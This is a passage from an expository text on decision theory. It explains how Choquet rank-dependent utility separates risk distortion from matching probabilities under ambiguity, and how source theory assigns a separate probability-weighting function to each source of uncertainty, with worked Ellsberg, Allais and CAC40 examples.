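V(X) = ∫u(X) d(g∘ν),

the Choquet integral of the act's utility with the event weight W = g∘ν.

The capacity ν is the person's matching probability, so it agrees with the stated odds for any event that has them. For acts that depend only on such events, the formula becomes rank-dependent utility, so u and g fully determine the person's attitude to risk. Ambiguity affects choices only through ν. Choquet expected utility is the special case in which g is the identity. A person whose ν is additive follows rank-dependent utility for all acts, with ν as a subjective probability.

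### One person in both paradoxes

This example again uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with blue balls in place of the black ones. A person has the risk distortion g(p) = p², and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 for nothing, 1 million dollars and 5 million dollars. If the prize is 1 million dollars, the value of a bet is the weight of the event it pays on.

| Event | Matching probability ν | Event weight W = ν² |
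|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Blue, or yellow, alone | 1/4 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| Red or blue; red or yellow | 7/12 | 49/144 ≈ 0.340 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 ≈ 0.444 |

Like most people, this person would rather bet on red than on blue, and on blue or yellow than on red or yellow. Anyone with this ν would make the same two choices under any strictly increasing g, not just squaring, because g(1/3) is larger than g(1/4) and g(2/3) is larger than g(7/12). If ν instead gave each colour 1/3 and each pair 2/3, the person would be indifferent in both cases whatever the shape of g.

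For the Allais choices we can use the version in Tversky and Wakker (1995), *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*. All the odds are known, so ν is just the stated probability. An 11 per cent chance of 1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015, so the person goes for the 5 million. The other choice is between 1 million for certain, which is worth 1, and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The lottery is worth

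0.10² × 1.5 + (0.99² − 0.10²) × 1 = 0.015 + 0.9701 = 0.9851,

so here the person takes the sure million. With g(p) = p the values would be 0.15 against 0.11 in the first choice and 1.04 against 1 in the second, and the person would choose the chance of 5 million both times. The reversal comes from g.

The two parts still interact in the final weights. Ambiguity lowers the matching probability for blue by 1/12 compared with red, and for red or yellow by 1/12 compared with blue or yellow. After squaring, these gaps become about 0.049 and 0.104, because p² is steeper at higher probabilities. An analyst who compared event weights would conclude that ambiguity bothers this person about twice as much when winning is likely, even though the effect on matching probabilities is the same.

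Few people seem to have a distortion like squaring, though it keeps the arithmetic simple. Tversky and Wakker describe the usual shape with two conditions they call bounded subadditivity. Raising a chance from p to p + q has no more effect than raising it from 0 to q, provided p + q is not too close to 1, and no more effect than raising it from 1 − q to certainty, provided p is not too close to 0. The function p² satisfies the second condition, which is behind the Allais choices. It fails the first, because going from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the weight while going from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09. Tversky and Wakker call violations rare, and cite an experiment in which the estimates for only 5 of 114 participants conflicted with bounded subadditivity.

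### From judged probabilities to choices alone

The idea of splitting a decision weight in this way is older than the Choquet models. The economist William Fellner wanted to study utility and people's reaction to uncertainty by separate methods. In *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, he hoped for operational concepts of the two that were practically "free from mutual contamination". Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, traces the split between belief and decision attitude to a 1961 article by Fellner.

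Tversky and Fox (1995), in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, developed the idea into what became known as the two-stage model. A person first judges how probable an event is, then treats the judged probability like a known chance of the same size. If J(A) is the judged probability of A, the event weight is W(A) = g(J(A)). Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, used the model to predict choices from people's probability judgments and their decisions about lotteries. Suppose a football fan judges that the home team has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and lottery choices show that g(0.6) is 0.36. With linear utility, the model predicts, without data from earlier football bets, that the fan will pay 36 dollars for a bet that pays 100 dollars if the home team wins.

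Fox and Tversky assume that the judgments follow support theory, a psychological account in which the judged probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, but those of an event's parts can sum to more than that of the whole event. This lets the model describe people who overrate each of several possibilities. But it cannot explain the preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn problem without some further element, because someone who gives red a probability of one half in both urns must, by the formula, value the two bets equally at g(½). The model also relies on what people say about probability, and many economists accept only choices as evidence about preferences.

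Wakker removed the need for judgments, in work he began with Tversky and finished alone after Tversky's death. He started from a pattern in choices that he calls less sensitivity to uncertainty than to risk. Let A and B be events that cannot both happen, say a small rise and a large rise in a stock index. Suppose a person matches A to a known chance of 0.3 and "A or B" to a known chance of 0.5, so adding B to A raises the matched chance by 0.2. The condition requires that B alone match a chance of at least 0.2. B must therefore add at least as much to the matched chance when it makes a prize possible as when it makes an already possible prize more likely. A mirror-image condition requires that removing B from the winning events lower the matched chance at least as much when the prize was certain as when it was already uncertain. Both conditions exclude cases too near the ends of the probability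 scale.

Wakker's theorem concerns bets that pay a single gain x. A bet on an event A has value W(A)u(x), and a bet with a known chance p of winning has value g(p)u(x). A person is less sensitive to uncertainty than to risk if and only if W = g∘ν for some subadditive ν. Subadditive here means that ν(A∪B) is at most ν(A) + ν(B) for disjoint events, away from the ends of the scale, and that the mirror-image property holds near certainty. The function ν is unique and gives each event's matching probability.

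As Wakker points out, one can always write W as g∘ν by defining ν as g⁻¹∘W. The theorem adds a link between a testable pattern of choice and the kind of ν that psychologists had already found in probability judgments. Because it uses only bets with one prize, it applies to almost every theory that replaces probabilities with nonlinear weights, but it doesn't determine how the person values an act with several outcomes.

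The three-colour urn is a counterexample to the pattern. The person in the table matches blue to 1/4 and "blue or yellow" to 2/3, so yellow adds 5/12 when it joins blue, although it matches only 1/4 alone. Wakker credits Martin Weber with noticing the problem in 1993. Tversky answered that the information in this urn is exceptional, because the numbers of blue and yellow balls are each unknown but their total is known.

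That may be true of most natural events, but Wakker's condition conflicts with much of ambiguity theory. Theorists often represent a strong dislike of ambiguity by a supermodular capacity, meaning that ν(A) + ν(B) is at most ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B). For disjoint events this reverses the inequality in subadditivity, so away from the ends of the scale only an additive ν satisfies both. Wakker has in mind people who cannot tell middling likelihoods apart, whereas a supermodular capacity describes someone who gives less weight to whatever is unknown, and the formula g∘ν can represent either.

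### Deriving the full model

Van Oosten and Wang derive the formula for acts with any number of outcomes, without requiring ν to be subadditive. The four regularity axioms that give every event a matching probability also imply that each act has exactly one certainty equivalent, a sure amount that the person finds as good as the act. The derivation also needs two more axioms. The main difficulty is defining a half-and-half mixture of two acts. Averaging the payoffs in dollars would work only for people with linear utility, so Van Oosten and Wang construct a midpoint from the person's own choices.

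The construction uses a coin-flip event, which is any event with a known probability of ½, here called heads. The subjective midpoint of 100 dollars and 0 dollars is the amount z that makes two acts equally good. The first act pays 100 dollars on heads and 0 on tails. If heads occurs, the second act pays the certainty equivalent of an even gamble between 100 and z. If tails occurs, it pays the certainty equivalent of an even gamble between z and 0. When z is 0, the second act is worse than the first because it pays less than 100 on heads and nothing on tails. When z is 100, it is better because it pays 100 on heads and something on tails. The second act's value rises continuously and strictly with z, so the two acts are equally good at exactly one z between 0 and 100.

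This z has a utility halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes, even for someone who distorts probabilities. Write k for g(½), and let x be the better outcome and y the worse. In an even gamble the better outcome gets weight k and the worse gets 1 − k. Equating the values of the two acts gives

k·u(x) + (1 − k)·u(y) = k² u(x) + 2k(1 − k)·u(z) + (1 − k)² u(y).

Moving the terms in x and y to one side gives k(1 − k)[u(x) + u(y)] = 2k(1 − k)·u(z). Dividing both sides by 2k(1 − k) gives u(z) = ½u(x) + ½u(y).

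For a person with g(½) = ¼ whose utility is the square root of money, the utility midpoint of 100 and 0 dollars should be 25 dollars, since 100, 0 and 25 dollars have utilities of 10, 0 and 5. An even gamble between 100 and 25 dollars has a value of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5 = 6.25, the same as 39.06 dollars for sure. An even gamble between 25 and 0 dollars has a value of 1.25, the same as 1.56 dollars for sure. An act that pays 39.06 dollars on heads and 1.56 on tails has a value of ¼ × 6.25 + ¾ × 1.25 = 2.5, which is also the value of 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. An experimenter could find the 25 dollars by trial and error without knowing g or u.

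The axiom of risk symmetry concerns two-step coin gambles with a best outcome x, a worst outcome y, and two outcomes z and z′ in between. In one gamble, heads leads to the certainty equivalent of an even chance of x or z, and tails leads to that of an even chance of z′ or y. In the other, z and z′ swap places. The axiom requires indifference between the two gambles. In the model, where k is the weight of heads, z has weight k(1 − k) before the swap, for heads then tails, and the same weight, (1 − k)k, after it, for tails then heads. A person whose weight for the better side of a coin depended on the size of the prizes would generally violate the axiom.

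The remaining axiom is subjective comonotonic independence. To mix two acts, one takes the subjective midpoint of their outcomes in each state. If X, Y and Z are pairwise comonotonic and the person is indifferent between X and Y, then mixing each with Z must preserve the indifference.

The restriction to comonotonic acts matters because of hedging. The person with the squared distortion is indifferent between a bet on blue and a bet on yellow, each worth 0.063. Mixing the blue bet with a yellow bet gives an act that pays the midpoint of 0 and 1 million on both colours, which has utility ½ and so a value of ½ × 4/9 ≈ 0.222. Mixing the yellow bet with another yellow bet leaves its value at 0.063. Independence without the restriction would rule out this difference in value, and would also rule out Ellsberg's choices. The restricted axiom allows the difference because bets on blue and yellow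 rank some states in opposite order.

Van Oosten and Wang's Theorem 1 states that a preference satisfies the six axioms if and only if it has the form ∫u(X) d(g∘ν), with u and g continuous and strictly increasing and ν a continuous capacity that agrees with the known probabilities. The harder half of the proof runs as follows:

1. For acts with finitely many outcomes, the axioms meet the conditions of an earlier theorem by Ghirardato, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Siniscalchi. That theorem supplies a utility function u and an event weight W.
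2. Risk conformity makes the person indifferent between bets on known events of equal probability, so these events have equal weights. On known events, then, W is a function of probability alone, and this function is g.
3. Continuity rules out jumps in g, and strict risk monotonicity makes it strictly increasing, so g has an inverse. Define ν as g⁻¹∘W. On a known event of probability p this gives g⁻¹(g(p)) = p.
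4. Acts with infinitely many outcomes are limits of simpler acts, and continuity carries the formula over to them.

Steps 2 and 3 also make g and ν unique, because the weights of known events determine g, and g and W together determine ν.

Theorem 7 covers the case of linear utility. A single axiom replaces both risk symmetry and its companion. Under this axiom, if X, Y and Z are pairwise comonotonic and X is as good as Y, then ½X + ½Z is as good as ½Y + ½Z, where the mixtures are now plain averages in dollars. The value of an act X becomes ∫X d(g∘ν). For known odds this is the dual theory that Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, in which aversion to risk comes entirely from the distortion. The axiom is easy to state and test, but it is strong because a constant act is comonotonic with every act. Someone who finds 25 dollars as good as a coin toss for 100 must therefore also find 12.50 dollars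 as good as a coin toss for 50, and 512.50 dollars as good as a coin toss between 550 and 500. Anyone who becomes less averse to a given gamble when richer violates the axiom.

Lara Buchak reached the same model in a different way. In Buchak (2025), *A Unified Treatment of Risk and Ambiguity within a Rank-Dependent Framework*, a decision-maker has "as-if" probabilities that are additive over events she considers unambiguous. They need not be additive over other events, and the departures from additivity represent her attitude to ambiguity. She then distorts all these probabilities according to her attitude to risk. Unlike Van Oosten and Wang, Buchak does not take a family of events with agreed probabilities as given. According to Van Oosten and Wang, she takes the existence of matching probabilities as an axiom, whereas they prove it.

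The better starting point depends on the use. In a laboratory with a random number generator that everyone trusts, Van Oosten and Wang's assumption is easy to accept, and their axioms let an experimenter check separately whether matches exist. Buchak's approach better suits someone who doubts the generator, because it relies on that person's own view of an event.

### Comparing two people

With ν isolated, one can compare two people's attitudes to ambiguity even if they differ about risk. Van Oosten and Wang call Bob more ambiguity averse than Ann if, whenever Ann finds a bet on an event of known probability at least as good as a bet on some event A, Bob does too. Their Theorem 2 shows that this holds exactly when Bob's ν is no higher than Ann's for any event. To see why greater ambiguity aversion implies a ν that is no higher, suppose Ann matches A to a known chance of 0.4. Bob must then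 find that chance at least as good as A, so his own match for A can't exceed 0.4.

Neither u nor g appears in the result, so a more ambiguity-averse person may still pay more for an ambiguous bet. Suppose Ann is the person in the table, and Bob has the same utility but takes known odds at face value. Bob's ν is 1/5 for blue and for yellow, 8/15 for red combined with either, and otherwise the same as Ann's. He is more ambiguity averse than Ann, yet a bet on blue is worth 0.2 to him and 0.063 to her. Ann's bid is lower mostly because of how she treats odds in general.

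Epstein used a more demanding comparison, which applies to all acts, whereas the definition above applies only to bets. Whenever the less averse person finds an act with known odds at least as good as another act, the more averse person must too, and likewise for strict preference. Proposition 6 shows that in this model the requirement holds only if both people have the same utility u and the same g, in addition to the ordering of ν. This is because the other act may also have known odds, so the two people must rank all lotteries identically, and such rankings determine u and g. Ann and Bob are therefore not comparable by Epstein's standard. However, the stricter standard gives a prediction about every act. If Ann and Bob did share u and g, Bob would never value an act more highly than Ann, however many outcomes it had.

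Calling someone averse to ambiguity, and not merely more averse than someone else, requires a neutral point. Van Oosten and Wang define a person as neutral if, whenever C has no overlap with A or B, the person prefers betting on A to betting on B exactly when he or she prefers betting on "A or C" to betting on "B or C". Ann violates this condition because she prefers red to blue but reverses the ranking when yellow is added to both. Theorem 3 states that, given the four regularity axioms, the condition holds if and only if ν is an ordinary probability measure. In outline, the proof matches disjoint events A and B to known events that are also disjoint. By the neutrality condition, "A or B" then matches the union of the two known events, whose probability is the sum of their probabilities. A neutral person may still make the Allais choices.

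For people who follow Choquet rank-dependent utility, this neutrality coincides with probabilistic sophistication, Epstein's benchmark. The two benchmarks conflict in the general framework but agree here because the model includes enough known events and applies the same g to all of them.

A person is then ambiguity averse if they are more ambiguity averse than some neutral person. By the two theorems, this means that some probability measure gives every event at least the value ν gives it, so the core of ν is not empty. Ann meets this condition because the measure that gives each colour probability 1/3 is never below her ν. Ghirardato and Marinacci's narrower benchmark led to a similar condition on the core of W, but with W, pessimism about known odds can be mistaken for ambiguity aversion.

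Using ν avoids that mistake. In Epstein's example of a pessimist who likes ambiguity, red has a matching probability of ⅓, and black and yellow have higher ones because their weights are higher. These add up to more than 1, so no probability measure can give every colour at least its matching probability. The core of ν is therefore empty and the person is not ambiguity averse, even though the core of W is not empty.

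The definition still leaves some people unclassified. Suppose an index can move in three ways, and ν is 0.4 for each movement and 0.6 for each pair. A probability measure in the core would have to give each movement at least 0.4, which is impossible because the three would sum to more than 1. The mirror-image definition of liking ambiguity requires a probability measure that nowhere exceeds ν. Such a measure would give each pair at most 0.6, and so each movement at least 0.4, which is also impossible. This person is not averse to ambiguity, fond of it or neutral toward it. The matches for an event and its complement always sum to 1, so a measure of aversion based on that sum would detect none. The person instead shows the insensitivity that Wakker's condition describes, which a single scale from averse to loving cannot represent.

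### Whether ν measures belief

Ann's value of 1/4 for blue is compatible with quite different states of mind. Buchak's phrase "as-if" probabilities is therefore more careful than a reading of the formula in which ν is what the person thinks likely and g is how he or she reacts.

Ann might be confident that the chance of blue lies between 1/4 and 5/12, and judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. Then blue gets 1/4, and "red or yellow", whose chance lies between 7/12 and 3/4, gets 7/12. Or she might regard every mixture of blue and yellow as possible, and average the lowest and highest chances with weights of 5/8 and 3/8. Blue's chance then runs from 0 to 2/3, and the average is 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4. For "red or yellow" the chance runs from 1/3 to 1, and the average is 5/8 × 1/3 + 3/8 × 1 = 7/12. The two methods also give the same values for all other events. In the first case Ann sees a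 little ambiguity and strongly dislikes it, while in the second she sees a great deal and dislikes it moderately. With the same u and g, both cases lead to identical choices over all acts on the urn, so an observer can't tell from ν which one describes Ann.

Wakker raised a related doubt about his own decomposition. People's matching probabilities for the two colours of an unknown urn sum to less than 1, and beliefs arguably should not. He suggested a further split, ν(A) = φ(β(A)), where β is belief and φ a catch-all for liking or disliking the source, so that W = g∘φ∘β. But choices about bets do not determine φ and β, for the same reason that W alone does not determine g and ν. Separating φ from β requires either asking people for their judgments, as in the two-stage model, or imposing conditions on β, such as additivity.

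Evidence from psychology suggests that the catch-all matters in practice. Heath and Tversky (1991) found in *Preference and Belief* that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject prefer betting on their own judgment to betting on a chance event they think equally likely, and will even pay a premium for it. A football expert who judges a win to be 60 per cent likely might then be indifferent between betting on the win and betting on a known chance of 65 per cent. The extra 5 points reflect the expert's confidence in their knowledge of football and should not be counted in the judged probability of a win.

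Matching may also affect the ν it measures. *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) found ambiguity aversion when people evaluated clear and vague bets together, but it seemed to disappear when people evaluated only one of them. Matching always puts the unknown event beside a known chance, so a ν measured that way may be a good guide to how someone chooses between a familiar and an unfamiliar investment, but a poor guide to what they would pay for the unfamiliar one alone.

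Another difficulty is the assumption that one g applies to every act. Kilka and Weber (2001), in *What Determines the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function under Uncertainty?*, kept the two stages but let the distortion vary with the type of uncertainty, and found that it had to vary to fit their data. This counts against the two-stage model, in which judged probabilities fix the inner part. Choquet rank-dependent utility can accommodate the result, because ν can take whatever values fit the bets as long as it agrees with the known odds. But ν then mixes the differences between sources with the person's beliefs.

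## A different distortion for each source of uncertainty

If the distortion has to vary with the type of uncertainty, as Kilka and Weber found, one can let it vary and keep beliefs additive. Source theory does this. A source of uncertainty is a family of events produced by one mechanism, such as one urn or one stock index. Within a source S, the weight of an event A is

W(A) = w_S(P_S(A)).

Here P_S is an ordinary subjective probability measure, and the source function w_S is the distortion the person applies to probabilities in that source. For known probabilities, w_S is the risk distortion g.

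Someone who treats a probability of one half as 0.45 for a coin but as 0.3 for an unknown urn has a different distortion function for each source. Separate functions can also describe Tversky and Fox's finding that basketball fans avoid ambiguity in Ellsberg's urns but seek it in basketball games.

Fellner suggested something similar in 1961, and experimenters were fitting source functions to data long before the method had a theory behind it. *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2025) supplied one within Savage's framework. In the manuscript version, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) argue that capacities are too general to work with except in very small problems. For an urn with ten colours, a capacity needs 1,022 numbers, one for each combination of colours other than none and all, whereas source theory needs nine probabilities and one curve.

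### What makes a source uniform

The formula applies only to a uniform source. Within such a source, the person ranks acts by their outcome distributions under a single measure P_S, and finds one act at least as good as another if the first is at least as likely to reach each outcome level. This is probabilistic sophistication confined to one source. The person must treat all even chances from the urn alike, but may treat them differently from an even chance on a coin.

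Ellsberg's three-colour urn is not a uniform source for people who make the usual choices, because no probability measure fits those choices. The urn combines a known split between red and the other colours with an unknown split between blue and yellow, so no single source function can describe all bets on it.

Theorem 9 of the manuscript derives uniformity from preferences. Its background assumptions are that the person values two-outcome acts by utilities and event weights, and that every event in the source divides into pieces of any smaller weight. The theorem then compares the source with itself in two ways:

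- Take two events that are equally good to bet on. Their complements must be equally good too.
- Divide the states into A₁, A₂ and A₃, and again into C₁, C₂ and C₃. Suppose A₁ is as good a bet as C₁, and "A₁ or A₂" is as good a bet as "C₁ or C₂". Then A₂ must be as good a bet as C₂, and betting against A₂ must be as good as betting against C₂.

The requirement on three-way divisions only has to hold over roughly the middle third of the likelihood scale. A technical axiom also rules out an infinite sequence of disjoint events that are all equally good to bet on and all matter to the person.

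The key step of the proof shows that adding the same event to two others never reverses their ranking. Let E be at least as good a bet as F, and let G overlap neither. The states can be divided into E, G and a remainder, or into F, G and another remainder. E and its remainder together make up "not G", as do F and its remainder. Since E is at least as good as F, E's remainder is no better than F's. Taking complements reverses this ranking, so "E or G", the complement of E's remainder, is at least as good as "F or G", the complement of F's remainder.

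A standard theorem from measurement theory then provides a probability measure P_S that ranks events as the person does. The event weight W ranks them in the same order, so W is an increasing function w_S of P_S. A dominance assumption extends the result from bets to acts with several outcomes.

Van Oosten and Wang use the same condition to define ambiguity neutrality, but they impose it on all events at once, including those with known odds. When applied only within one source, the condition gives additive probabilities but does not determine how the person treats those probabilities compared with known odds.

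### Matching one source to another

Let 𝒞 be a source that serves as the standard and 𝒜 a source to compare with it. For an event of subjective probability p in 𝒜, find an event in 𝒞 that is equally good to bet on, and call its probability φ(p). Equal bets have equal weights, so w_C(φ(p)) = w_A(p), and therefore

φ = w_C⁻¹∘w_A and w_A = w_C∘φ.

Baillon and colleagues call φ, the matching function between the two sources, a pmatcher. If 𝒞 consists of events with known odds, φ converts an event's subjective probability into its matching probability. For the football expert who judges a win 60 per cent likely but matches it to a known chance of 65 per cent, φ(0.6) = 0.65.

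The definition needs w_C to have an inverse, so w_C cannot have flat stretches. The paper's online appendix relied on this property of the risk distortion before proving it, and *Addition to Online Appendix to "Source Theory"* (2025) repairs the argument. Suppose g took the same value at 0.3 and 0.4. Then removing any piece with probability up to 0.1 from an event of probability 0.4 would not change the event's weight, so such pieces would not matter to the person. But the richness assumption provides infinitely many disjoint pieces that do matter. Each would need a probability above 0.1, so their total probability would exceed 1, which is impossible.

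In w_A = w_C∘φ, the function φ acts first, on the probability, and w_C then distorts the result. Economists usually compare attitudes in the opposite order, as in Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt's comparison of risk aversion, which applies a concave function to utility after it has been computed. The equivalent here would be w_A = θ∘w_C, where θ turns weights into weights. φ is more convenient than θ for comparing bets on an event with bets against it, because φ acts on probabilities, and the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1. θ acts on weights, which obscure this relation. If w_C(p) = p², for example, events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have weights of 0.01 and 0.81, which do not sum to 1.

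### Source preference and insensitivity

A person prefers source 𝒞 to source 𝒜 if, whenever a bet on an event in 𝒜 is as good as a bet on an event in 𝒞, betting against the first is no better than betting against the second. Theorem 11 states that this holds exactly when

φ(p) + φ(1 − p) ≤ 1 for every p.

To see why, take an event of probability p in 𝒜. It matches an event in 𝒞 of probability φ(p), and its complement matches an event in 𝒞 of probability φ(1 − p). Betting against the second event in 𝒞 wins with probability 1 − φ(1 − p). Preferring 𝒞 means that φ(p) is at most 1 − φ(1 − p). When 𝒞 has known odds, this preference is ambiguity aversion. φ(p) can still be above p at some probabilities, as long as φ(p) and φ(1 − p) add up to at most 1.

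Insensitivity concerns events in the middle of the scale. In a three-way division, the middle event contributes whatever it adds to the weight of the best-ranked event. A source 𝒜 is more insensitive than 𝒞 if, when the best, middle and worst events have the same weights in both sources, moving the middle event to either extreme raises its weight at least as much in 𝒜 as in 𝒞. By Theorem 12, this is equivalent to two conditions on φ:

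φ(q) ≥ φ(p + q) − φ(p) whenever p + q ≤ d,

1 − φ(1 − q) ≥ φ(p + q) − φ(p) whenever p ≥ b.

The right-hand side is the effect of raising a subjective probability from p to p + q. The effects of raising it from 0 to q and from 1 − q to 1 are on the left. The range from b to d is the insensitivity region, and a wider region makes the comparison more informative. Baillon and colleagues suggest that events with matching probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 can usually serve as the region's limits.

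These inequalities have the form of Tversky and Wakker's bounded subadditivity, but the limits b and d replace the phrases "not too close to 0" and "not too close to 1", whose logical status Tversky and Wakker had left open. The limits are essential because without them φ(q) + φ(1 − q) would have to equal 1, and nobody could be both insensitive and averse to a source. Setting p = 1 − q in the upper inequality would give φ(q) ≥ 1 − φ(1 − q), and setting p = 0 in the lower one would give the reverse.

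Defining insensitivity instead by an inverse-S shape, concave up to some point and convex beyond it, would require locating the turning point, which is hard because measured curves are nearly straight in the middle. Moving that point from 0.3 to 0.4 would also require the curve to be concave rather than convex between those values, whereas widening an insensitivity region only applies the same inequalities to more cases. These inequalities also apply to events without probabilities, where a turning point has no obvious counterpart.

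Insensitivity to known odds appears to reflect how well people discriminate between probabilities, and vague information makes discrimination harder. Baillon and colleagues therefore treat inverse-S weighting and the perception of ambiguity as two forms of the same insensitivity. When the odds are known, this insensitivity depends only on the person's ability to discriminate, but vague information from an unfamiliar source increases it, and φ represents that increase.

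### One person's bets on the CAC40

The manuscript illustrates the method with a participant in an experiment that Mohammed Abdellaoui and three co-authors published in 2011. The source is the French stock index CAC40, which passed a test of uniformity for this person. The fitted functions are

g(p) = exp(−1.06(−ln p)^0.47) for known odds,

w_A(p) = exp(−1.14(−ln p)^0.15) for the index.

With a factor and an exponent of 1, either formula would return p itself. A smaller exponent makes the curve flatter in the middle, and the exponent for the index is about a third of the one for known odds. The matching function follows from setting the two weights equal:

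1.14(−ln p)^0.15 = 1.06(−ln φ(p))^0.47.

Solving for φ(p) gives approximately exp(−1.17(−ln p)^0.32). The exponent is 0.15/0.47, and the factor is 1.14/1.06 raised to the power 1/0.47.

| Subjective probability of the index event | Weight of a known chance of this size | Weight of the index event | Matching known chance φ(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
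| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

This person would rather bet on an index event they consider 10 per cent likely than on a known 20 per cent chance, so they seek ambiguity when winning is unlikely. But they would choose a known 60 per cent chance over an index event they consider 90 per cent likely. They switch from ambiguity seeking to ambiguity aversion at a subjective probability of about 0.285, where φ(p) equals p.

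The insensitivity is large. Raising the subjective probability from 0 to 0.1 adds about 22 points to the matching probability, compared with about 3 points for an increase from 0.4 to 0.5 and about 43 points for an increase from 0.9 to 1. Baillon and colleagues report that the insensitivity region for φ runs from 0 to 0.975.

The person also prefers known odds to the index overall. The matching probabilities of two complementary events sum to 0.71 when their subjective probabilities are both ½, and to 0.78 when they are 0.1 and 0.9. Under the fitted formula, the sum exceeds 1 when one event has a subjective probability below about 0.0008. Strictly, this violates the condition in Theorem 11, but it probably reflects the choice of formula more than the person's taste for bets on very unlikely events.

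An act with three outcomes shows how little weight the middle one can get. Suppose an act pays 100 dollars if the index does very well, 50 dollars if it does moderately and nothing if it does badly, with subjective probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With rank-dependent weights, the middle outcome gets only 0.44 − 0.27 = 0.17, despite its probability of 0.8. If utility is linear, the act is worth about 36 dollars, compared with an expected payoff of 50 dollars. If the same probabilities were known odds, the middle outcome would get a weight of 0.48 and the act would be worth about 45 dollars.

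### Indifferent to ambiguity without being neutral

A person can be highly insensitive and still have no overall preference between known and unknown odds. Example 16 in the manuscript describes someone who follows expected utility for a known urn and has an insensitive source function for an unknown one, with w(p) + w(1 − p) = 1 for every p. Whenever this person matches an event to a known chance of p, they match its complement to 1 − p. Baillon and colleagues call this ambiguity indifference, though many authors would call it ambiguity neutrality. They reserve "neutrality" for people who apply the same function to the source as to known odds.

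The function √p/(√p + √(1 − p)) has the required properties. (The manuscript's example of a symmetric function has squares in place of the square roots, so it underweights small probabilities instead of overweighting them.) The square-root function turns 0.1 into 0.25, leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.9 into 0.75. Suppose the person has linear utility and considers each colour in an unknown ten-colour urn equally likely. They would pay 25 dollars for a 100-dollar bet on one colour from that urn, but only 10 dollars for the same bet on a known urn. For a bet on nine of the ten colours, they would pay 75 dollars with the unknown urn and 90 with the known one. Ellsberg expected this reversal for his ten-colour urns. A test that used only even chances, or only added up complementary matches, would not detect this difference between the urns.

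Van Oosten and Wang's definitions do not classify the person who matches each of three index movements to a probability of 0.4 and each pair to 0.6, but the same description fits this person too. If the subjective probability of each movement is ⅓, φ turns ⅓ into 0.4 and ⅔ into 0.6. This pattern combines ambiguity indifference with insensitivity.

Theorem 14 shows that if two sources are equally preferred and equally insensitive over a wide enough region, their source functions are identical, so no third component is needed to establish neutrality. Equal preference makes φ(p) + φ(1 − p) equal to 1, so φ(½) = ½. Below one half, φ(p + q) is at most φ(p) + φ(q) if 𝒜 is at least as insensitive as 𝒞, and at least φ(p) + φ(q) if 𝒞 is at least as insensitive as 𝒜. Equal insensitivity therefore makes the two sides equal, so φ is a straight line from 0 to ½. Since φ(½) = ½, that line is the identity,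 and by symmetry φ is also the identity above ½.

### Where source theory and the two-stage model part

Inside a uniform source, Choquet rank-dependent utility and source theory describe the same event weight. Since w_S = g∘φ,

W = w_S∘P_S = g∘φ∘P_S = g∘ν, with ν = φ∘P_S.

The person above gives a weight of 0.34 to an index event with a subjective probability of 0.5. We can obtain this weight by applying the index's source function to 0.5, or by applying the risk distortion to a matching probability of 0.35. We cannot distinguish these descriptions by observing bets on the index.

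Source theory adds the condition on ν that a single increasing function must turn all the matching probabilities in the source into additive probabilities. If this condition holds, bets also determine Wakker's further split of ν into a belief β and an attitude φ to the source, because only one additive β ranks the events of a rich source correctly.

That measure may or may not be what the person believes. Baillon and colleagues allow that P_S "may merely be a mathematical device", but also offer a more substantial reading of it as the beliefs of a "Bayesian twin" who has the same attitude to risk but is neutral to ambiguity. In Tversky and Fox's two-stage model, by contrast, the inner part is the probability the person states when asked.

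The two-stage model can therefore make predictions that source theory does not. Support theory makes the judged probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1, so the two-stage model requires their matching probabilities to also sum to 1. However, the CAC40 participant's matches for two equally likely halves sum to 0.71. For three or more separate events, both theories allow the matches to sum to more than 1. In source theory, this can happen even when beliefs are additive, because an insensitive φ raises small probabilities. For example, the square-root function above turns three probabilities of ⅓ into about 0.41 each, or 1.24 in total.

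Source theory is harder to apply to acts that draw on several sources, such as a bet that pays if the CAC40 rises and a coin lands heads. Choquet rank-dependent utility assigns this combined event a matching probability, as it does any other event. In source theory, neither the index's source function w_A nor the risk distortion g applies to it. One could treat all events involving the index and the coin as one larger source, but this source cannot be uniform if w_A and g differ. A single function would have to turn probabilities into weights for every event in the larger source, so it would have to equal g for events about the coin alone and w_A for events about the index alone.

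The restriction limits one of the theory's intended applications. Baillon and colleagues propose that separate functions for domestic and foreign shares can explain why investors hold so many domestic ones. This explanation works for a choice between a domestic and a foreign investment, but the return on a portfolio containing both depends on events from both sources. Valuing that portfolio requires a more general capacity or further assumptions about how the sources combine.

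### Whether known probabilities form one source

Source theory gives each unknown source its own function but treats all known probabilities as one source with a single g. Armantier and Treich (2016), in *The Rich Domain of Risk*, challenged this assumption with two experiments. They found that people treat bets on simple events systematically differently from bets on more complex ones, even when both have known probabilities. A bet that two fair coins will land the same way up, for example, is more complex than a bet on one coin because one must do some arithmetic to see that it has an even chance of winning. Attitudes to the complex bets were also closely associated with attitudes to ambiguity.

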